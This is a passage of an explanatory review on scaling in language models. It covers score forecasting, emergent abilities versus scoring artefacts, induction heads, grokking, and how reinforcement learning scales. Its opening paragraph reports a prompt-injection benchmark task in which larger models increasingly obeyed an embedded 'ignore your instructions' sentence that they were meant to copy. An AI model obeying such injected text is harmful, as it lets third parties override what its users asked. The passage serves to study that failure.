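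Other failures persisted. On the task with famous sayings, a version of GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In a task called Prompt Injection, models had to copy out or capitalise sentences, including one that told them to ignore their instructions. They improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP as they learned to follow the pattern, then got worse because they increasingly obeyed the sentence they were supposed to copy. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to keep improving.

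The contest can't show how common these failures are, because it rewarded people for finding them. McKenzie and colleagues gave no top prizes, partly because the entries did not convincingly show that the failures would matter in practice. But forecasters usually assume that a trend will at least keep its direction, and even a few reversals show that this assumption needs checking for each task.

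### Equal loss, equal ability

A developer who only wants to know which of two designs is better can avoid much of this trouble. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that if two models trained on the same data have the same loss, they have the same abilities. In their 2026 study of very small models, Lourie and colleagues report that the 2025 result held across differences in size, training settings, network design and even tokenizer. They also ran a modest check of their own, testing the two versions of a network from their scaling experiments on several easy benchmarks, including ARC-Easy. When they plotted accuracy against loss, both versions followed a single trend.

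This finding is compatible with the irregular curves. Suppose that accuracy on some task rises, dips and rises again as loss falls. Two models with a loss of 2.0 could still have the same accuracy, even though nobody could have predicted that accuracy from models with a loss of 2.5. The correspondence therefore makes loss a fair basis for comparing models, though it doesn't let us predict their scores. If one design reaches every loss with half the compute of another, it also gets every associated ability with half the compute, whatever those abilities turn out to be.

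Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence breaks down when the training data change. This rules out some of the most useful comparisons, such as those between possible mixtures of training text. The K2 Team and Meta both used score forecasts to choose a mixture. The change in data may also explain the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, because the models in those comparisons had learned from different text.

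### Forecasting from the start of a run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network, NeuNeu, rather than a chosen formula to predict how a language model's scores will develop. NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs with publicly available checkpoints, each tested on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, it uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the language model's probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens of text. It estimates a range for the score after any given amount of further training.

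NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. Hu and colleagues gave the curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But the curves did not use the early scores from the new run. Those scores were valuable, since about 90% of NeuNeu's improvement remained when the researchers withheld the token probabilities.

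The errors are easier to judge beside those of a very simple method, which always predicts the average score from the earlier runs:

| Benchmark | Average of earlier runs | S-shaped curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 points | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| BoolQ | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |

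On MMLU, the S-shaped curve barely beat the simple method. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and their MMLU scores varied so little that even a poor method could predict them closely. An average error of 2 points would be more impressive for models whose scores were changing quickly. But NeuNeu did well on unfamiliar models, including some with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different type of network. The S-shaped curves' errors were about four times as large on these models as on familiar ones.

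NeuNeu can't predict a model's score before training begins, because it needs data from a fifth of the run. It is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run. In a test by Hu and colleagues, NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also extrapolates from the earlier part of a run, but uses task-specific measures instead of average loss. For OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, forecasting ARC-Challenge accuracy from average loss gave a typical error of 13 points with an exponential curve and 7 points with an S-shaped one. Forecasting from one of the task-specific measures gave an error of 2 points. This supports the idea that average loss obscures information about particular skills, though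 a good result on one benchmark might be luck.

### When a forecast deserves trust

The most accurate forecasts based on small models came from developers who kept the training method fixed as they scaled up. Even with a fixed method, a developer can expect a forecast to be off by several points on a typical benchmark and by more on one that is hard to predict. Developers can check in advance for conditions that make larger errors less likely.

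The small models used for prediction need to score above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites recent work in which a formula with two constants fitted accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss, as long as models already scored above chance. Whether they do can depend on the question's format, so results on the same question can be predictable in one format but not in another. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole answers, which reveals gradual progress even in small models. If they had listed the options and asked for a letter, as many tests do, models with fewer than several billion parameters would have shown almost no ability.

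A forecaster can also measure how noisy a benchmark is. For ten benchmarks, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much one small model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints, and compared this with their forecasting errors. The correlation was 0.82, so their forecasts tended to be worse on benchmarks where the loss fluctuated more. They had left two of the ten, BoolQ and WinoGrande, out of their main results because of the noise.

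BoolQ also shows why one accurate forecast proves little. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss was wrong by 11.4%, and the accuracy predicted from the true loss was wrong by 4.3%. The two errors happened to cancel, so the final prediction was wrong by only 1.8%. A record of many forecasts, including the failures, is much better evidence, and it lets the forecaster give a realistic margin of error. NeuNeu's ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time.

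Finally, the forecast has to cover the model that people will use. Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores at the end of the main stage of pretraining, before the developers of OLMo 2 continued training on more carefully chosen data. That later training can change scores a great deal, and by different amounts for models of different sizes. When Meta gave its 8-billion-parameter model some extra training that included practice problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, its score on similar problems improved by 24%. The same training made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, so extrapolating the gain from the small model would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

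## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the way ability is scored?

In early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had only three examples of abrupt gains and did not know how common they were. Within months, a team led by Jason Wei at Google published a much longer list. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that the way ability was scored had produced many of the jumps on that list.

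### Abilities that only larger models have

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As training compute increases, scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise well above it. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

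One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then began to succeed at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA dialogue models began to succeed at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

Some plateaus lasted much longer. No size of GPT-3 or Chinchilla scored above chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which shared GPT-3's basic design, eventually scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's training compute.

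For a count, Wei and colleagues used BIG-bench, a benchmark of over 200 tasks. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that its creators wanted to predict what future models would be able to do, and let anyone submit a task. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of the tasks by hand:

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Stayed near chance, then jumped | 67 |
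| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 |
| Followed some other pattern, or were too noisy to classify | 40 |

Performance jumped on nearly a third of the tasks, including 42 where it jumped only with PaLM. The researchers acknowledge that labelling these jumps involves judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as near chance. The labels also depend on a task's difficulty. Performance rose smoothly on five versions of a simple arithmetic task but jumped on a harder one. The same ability can also appear at different model sizes. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, although those models had more parameters and used more training compute.

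### How scoring can turn a smooth gain into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the fact that many tests give no credit for an answer unless every token in it is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the power of ten:

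| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors and adds about 80 points.

A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions. On a test with 10,000 questions, it would probably get about ten right. Researchers who use the smaller test will conclude that the model can't do the task, and a later rise will seem sudden.

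Multiple-choice tests work differently, because the answer may be a single letter, and a small shift in probability between the options can change the mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a hidden score improves gradually but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The result on one question can therefore flip suddenly. But the average over hundreds of questions jumps only if the model crosses the threshold on many of them at about the same scale. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average will climb slowly, so thresholds alone don't fully explain a jump on a long multiple-choice test.

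There is a similar gap in the explanation for longer answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematical model, the loss per token, L, falls as a power law in the number of parameters, and the chance of getting all K tokens right is

exact-match accuracy ≈ e^(−K × L)

For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, K × L must fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a factor of 22. That factor is the same for answers of any length. With longer answers, the rise happens in larger models but is no steeper on a logarithmic scale. A steep rise also requires the loss on that task to fall quickly.

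GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this picture. Accuracy rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, which implies that the loss on a whole answer fell 11-fold while model size grew 13-fold. A power law through these two points has an exponent of about 0.93. At 6 billion parameters, it gives an accuracy of 0.6%, consistent with the reported scores of under 1%. One smooth curve can therefore account for the apparent jump, though three data points are weak evidence. However, the exponent is twelve times the one Kaplan and colleagues found for loss on ordinary text. All-or-nothing scoring explains why the early progress was invisible, but it doesn't explain why the models improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

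### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with model size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance when only exact answers counted.

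This is good evidence, because neither the models nor their answers changed between the two scorings. But the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so the experiment can't show how smooth the improvement was between those two sizes.

For BIG-bench, the team had to rely mostly on published results. They looked for jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the median change in score from one model size to the next. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60 would give 59, while scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 would give 4. High values appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand occurred under two measures, multiple-choice grading and exact string match. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks used those two measures to begin with.

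A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared when the outputs were scored with the continuous Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with about 220 tasks, 40 measures per task and 10 model families, there are tens of thousands of possible curves, and a few will look abrupt by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes jumps created on purpose in image models, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. They produced a similar effect by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that the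 choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps seen in language models.

The paper concludes that some of the reported abilities seem to be mirages, but it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

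### Jumps that remain under other scores

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell even in models that still scored near chance. Both sides therefore agree that models can improve before their scores jump. But Wei and colleagues could not use the falling loss to predict when scores would begin to rise.

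They also found that jumps on three tasks with written answers persisted under measures that give partial credit. One was BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that an answer shares with a reference text. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this reply by showing that BLEU itself can rise sharply when errors per token fall smoothly.

Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tasks are harder to attribute to scoring. On three such tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together at first, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. They diverged only at the scale where accuracy began to improve. The early fall in loss could therefore have come from models becoming less overconfident, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

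The Brier score has the same weakness. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model assigned and the correct ones, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on an option chosen at random scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model can pick the right answer more often than chance. A smooth Brier curve for LaMDA is therefore weak evidence that its skill improved smoothly.

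Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in scores as loss fell, rather than as models grew. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and two Chinese counterparts), all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

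On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, the researchers also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. It too stayed flat until the same threshold, so marking answers right or wrong can't fully explain the plateaus. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. The researchers didn't repeat the check for the two mathematics benchmarks, where a single slip in a long calculation can spoil the final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain those plateaus.

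*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format, so even the MMLU threshold may not mark the point where models gain new knowledge. A model might be able to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" long before it can pick the letter beside "Canberra" from four options.

For many uses, however, an all-or-nothing score is appropriate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.99, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding at producing ten correct tokens in a row. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. Their argument implies that a developer who tracked accuracy per token could have predicted this change, but the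 change matters just as much to the user.

### When luck decides which models succeed

Most scaling charts show one training run for each model size. But each run also depends on a number called the seed, which determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues repeated training with many seeds and found that runs that differed only in their seed could produce models with very different abilities.

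In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly failed and one that did well, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

Exact-match scoring did not create the two groups, because they still appeared when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. The researchers also found a true minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to handle the longer sums, however wide they were, and highly successful models first appeared at three layers. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger than that, so a chart with one run per size would put the threshold too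 high.

A chart based on one model of each size can be misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Average performance rises in a straight line, but a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The size at which the jump appears depends on luck. In most other cases, the chart would zigzag.

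The MMLU experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers made 80 copies and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to different random values. They trained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% because they did not give valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above 25% on the same mixture. The copies also formed separate groups when measured by their loss on MMLU answers, but not when measured by their ordinary training loss.

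These results support part of each side's case. A given model either has the skill or lacks it, and the difference still appears under a continuous score. But the probability of acquiring the skill can change smoothly with scale, so there may be no particular size at which it becomes possible. Nobody knows how often this happens in the largest models, because training one is too expensive to repeat 80 times.

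### Sudden learning during training

Another explanation, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes to Lu and colleagues, is that emergent abilities are really a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning. In-context learning means using information in the prompt, such as examples, to work out what to do. This explanation may be right about many tasks, but in-context learning can itself appear suddenly, so the sudden jumps would still need explaining.

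Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced part of in-context learning to induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the components that relate tokens to one another. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Agnes Quill", an induction head makes "Quill" more likely after the next "Agnes".

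Induction heads form during a short period of training and cause a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models have no such bump. Olsson and colleagues note that an ability such as arithmetic would change the loss too little to see on the curve, but induction heads have a visible effect because repeated sequences are common in all kinds of text.

The change is even clearer in a small network with a single task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a network trained to choose a label using examples in its context. The network first learned to pick at random between the two labels in those examples. Then induction circuits formed, and its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

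These jumps happen during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose abruptly at a time that varied from seed to seed. Larger models usually learned the task earlier. Some small models never learned it, but every model with at least 160 million parameters did. If every model trains for the same number of steps, a skill that larger models learn sooner will be missing from some small models and present in all the large ones.

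A chart of probability can also hide early progress, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat. The researchers therefore also tested what caused the jump. They took a model from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with the patterns from the same heads just after it. This recovered most of the later performance. Before the jump, the model had lacked one component, the ability to attend to the right earlier tokens, but it could already do most of the rest of the task.

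They then trained small models on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each digit of the answer depended on a few digits of the input. The loss stayed flat for long periods while the model searched for the relevant input digits, then dropped each time it found them for one more digit of the answer. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right digits, the plateaus disappeared. In another task, making the input longer, which left the model more tokens to search for the few relevant ones, was enough to turn smooth learning into abrupt learning. With the longest inputs, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps.

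### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a different kind of sudden change, which they called grokking, in small networks trained on artificial tasks with limited data. A network could fit all its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. If training continued long enough, its accuracy on new examples sometimes rose to 100%. This took longer with smaller datasets. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the jumps in their own experiments, where the training loss dropped suddenly. With grokking, the training loss has already levelled off before the improvement, so it can't be used to predict it.

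It is unclear how much grokking matters for large language models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of artificial task where it was first seen. Grokking therefore depends on how a network is trained and isn't inevitable. Du and colleagues note that large models usually underfit their training data as a whole, whereas grokking occurs in models that overfit. But they think a model could fit some patterns, such as addition, long before it fits the rest.

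### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many sudden gains. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) breaks their theory into three assumptions: networks learn separate skills, called quanta; they learn the most useful skills first; and how often a skill is needed falls as a power law with its rank in usefulness.

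A toy version shows how this works. Suppose that each token requires exactly one skill, and that the kth most common skill is needed for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens. The first skill covers half of all tokens, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and all the shares add up to 1. A model has a loss of 1 on tokens whose skill it lacks and 0 on the others. Each share equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so when we add up the shares of the skills that a model hasn't learned, almost everything cancels. After n skills, the remaining loss is

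L = 1/(n + 1)

| Skills learned | Loss | Share of tokens that need the next skill | Cut in remaining loss from learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 in 110 | 9% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,100 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,001,000 | 0.1% |

The model learns each skill abruptly, but after the first few dozen, the individual steps would be too small to see on a chart. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to model size, doubling the size of a large model halves its loss almost exactly. A developer could predict this without knowing what the next thousand skills will be. If a task needs all of the 20th, 300th and 900th skills, a model will keep failing it until it has learned the 900th.

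Real loss falls much more slowly than in this example. If the shares fall in proportion to k^−(1 + α), the loss falls roughly as n^−α. An exponent α of about 0.35, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, would therefore require rare skills to be much more common than they are here. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

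Theories without separate skills also predict a power law, so a smooth loss curve isn't evidence for this theory. Watching models learn individual skills provides better evidence. Baherwani and colleagues did this and regard their results as support for the theory, but they also found that models with different random seeds learned the parts of an artificial task in different orders. Usefulness can therefore determine the order of learning only on average.

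### Which jumps are real

*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claimed jump should still appear when the score is changed, when the prompt is changed, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and that a mechanism should explain it. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic fails the first check because it becomes a steep but continuous improvement when the score gives partial credit and the test is large enough. Many of the jumps on BIG-bench would probably do the same, although those that disappeared only under the Brier score should be re-examined.

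Performance on MMLU still plateaus under a different scoring method, but the evidence on answer formats suggests that it might not with a different prompt. When a model begins to beat chance on MMLU, something has changed, but a developer could easily be wrong about what the model has learned.

Induction heads are the best candidate for a real jump, since researchers can see the change in the loss and identify its mechanism. The split between successful and failed seeds also remains under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model, including vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.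 Most of this evidence comes from small models and simple skills, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

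## Does reinforcement learning improve models predictably as compute grows?

The scaling laws for loss describe pretraining. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Research on how this stage scales is only a few years old, and its forecasts cover a much narrower range of compute than those for pretraining.

### Learning from attempts

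Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. In a typical set-up, the model attempts the same problem 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time. A verifier checks each final answer, or runs each program against tests, and gives 1 for success and −1 for failure. The training procedure then subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so each success gets an adjusted score of 1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. The procedure raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive adjusted scores and lowers it for those with negative ones. The cycle then repeats, often thousands of times.

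If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.16%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

There is no reason to expect the returns from reinforcement learning to follow the pretraining laws. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it gets a single right-or-wrong mark, at most one bit of information, for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour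 of training. The success rate also has to level off eventually, as any accuracy score does.

### An S-shaped curve

The largest public test of predictability comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the share of attempts at these that succeeded. That pass rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increased:

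R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, the rate that the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, which give:

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
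|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training, then continued training to 100,000. The results closely matched the forecast. However, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours, so the curve predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points. Such a small change is easier to forecast correctly than a large improvement.

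The accuracy of the forecast still depended on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours implied that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, but the actual rate levelled off near 65%. The researchers also made successful forecasts for shorter runs, fitting the curve to the first 8,000 of 16,000 hours, and for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta.

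These forecasts apply only to stable training. One widely used method broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more attempts ran past the length limit before reaching an answer. The forecasts also cover only new problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with few attempts per update, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early even though the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising.

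### What raises the ceiling

Some changes helped the model reach its ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling itself:

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| More attempts per update | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Standard recipe, Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

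Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling, so these differences are probably real. A developer who stopped both runs after 2,542 hours would probably have rejected the better method, because by then the standard run had made half of its gain and the run with longer attempts had made only 6% of its own.

Small technical details can matter as much as these choices. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But in the finished recipe, undoing any one change, including this one, left the ceiling about the same. A change that raises the ceiling in one recipe may therefore not raise it in another, because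 its effect depends on the rest of the recipe.

A developer can also use a model's pretraining loss to help predict how well it will perform after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning and found that those with lower pretraining loss scored higher. The correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the compute for reinforcement learning increased.

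### Two curves that fit equally well

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. For each copy, they fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 training steps. The straight line assumes that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They then continued to step 350, by which point training had used almost twice as much compute.

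The straight line and the S-shaped curve both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the early data couldn't show which one later results would follow. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for programming and planning.

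Reinforcement learning can be predictable over a wider range of compute in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two computer games at up to 100 times the compute used to fit its scaling laws. Elo scores, which rate players by comparing their results, were much more predictable than average points per game.

### New abilities, or easier access to old ones?

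A rising pass rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it solves familiar ones more consistently. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. An invented test with two problems shows how the comparison can reverse as k grows:

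| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also make it miss some it would otherwise have found. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger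 model's written reasoning expanded the range of problems it could solve.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind successful answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

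However, Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, an experiment in which a small model received 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and reportedly developed solution strategies beyond those of the original. Cheng and colleagues found that one-attempt scores most often rose while 1,024-attempt scores fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%.

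Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that the model learned new strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

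The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in ten, the model could arguably already solve it, but to a user the ability is new. To predict what reinforcement learning would achieve, a developer could sample the original model many times and see which problems it ever solved. That would often be a useful guide, but on BoxNet even 1,024 attempts would have missed about a sixth of the problems, which the trained model later solved.

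### What does each gain cost?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to estimate how much performance improves with compute. On a mathematics test, using 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times the compute for inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. Extrapolating from the o1 figures alone gives about 4,300 times, but the o3 chart shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

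He then extended the estimate to a whole generation of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching one step would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

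The early gains still added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning initially used so little. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached equal amounts with Grok 4 in 2025 and other leading developers were close, so he expected gains from small increases in total compute to end soon.

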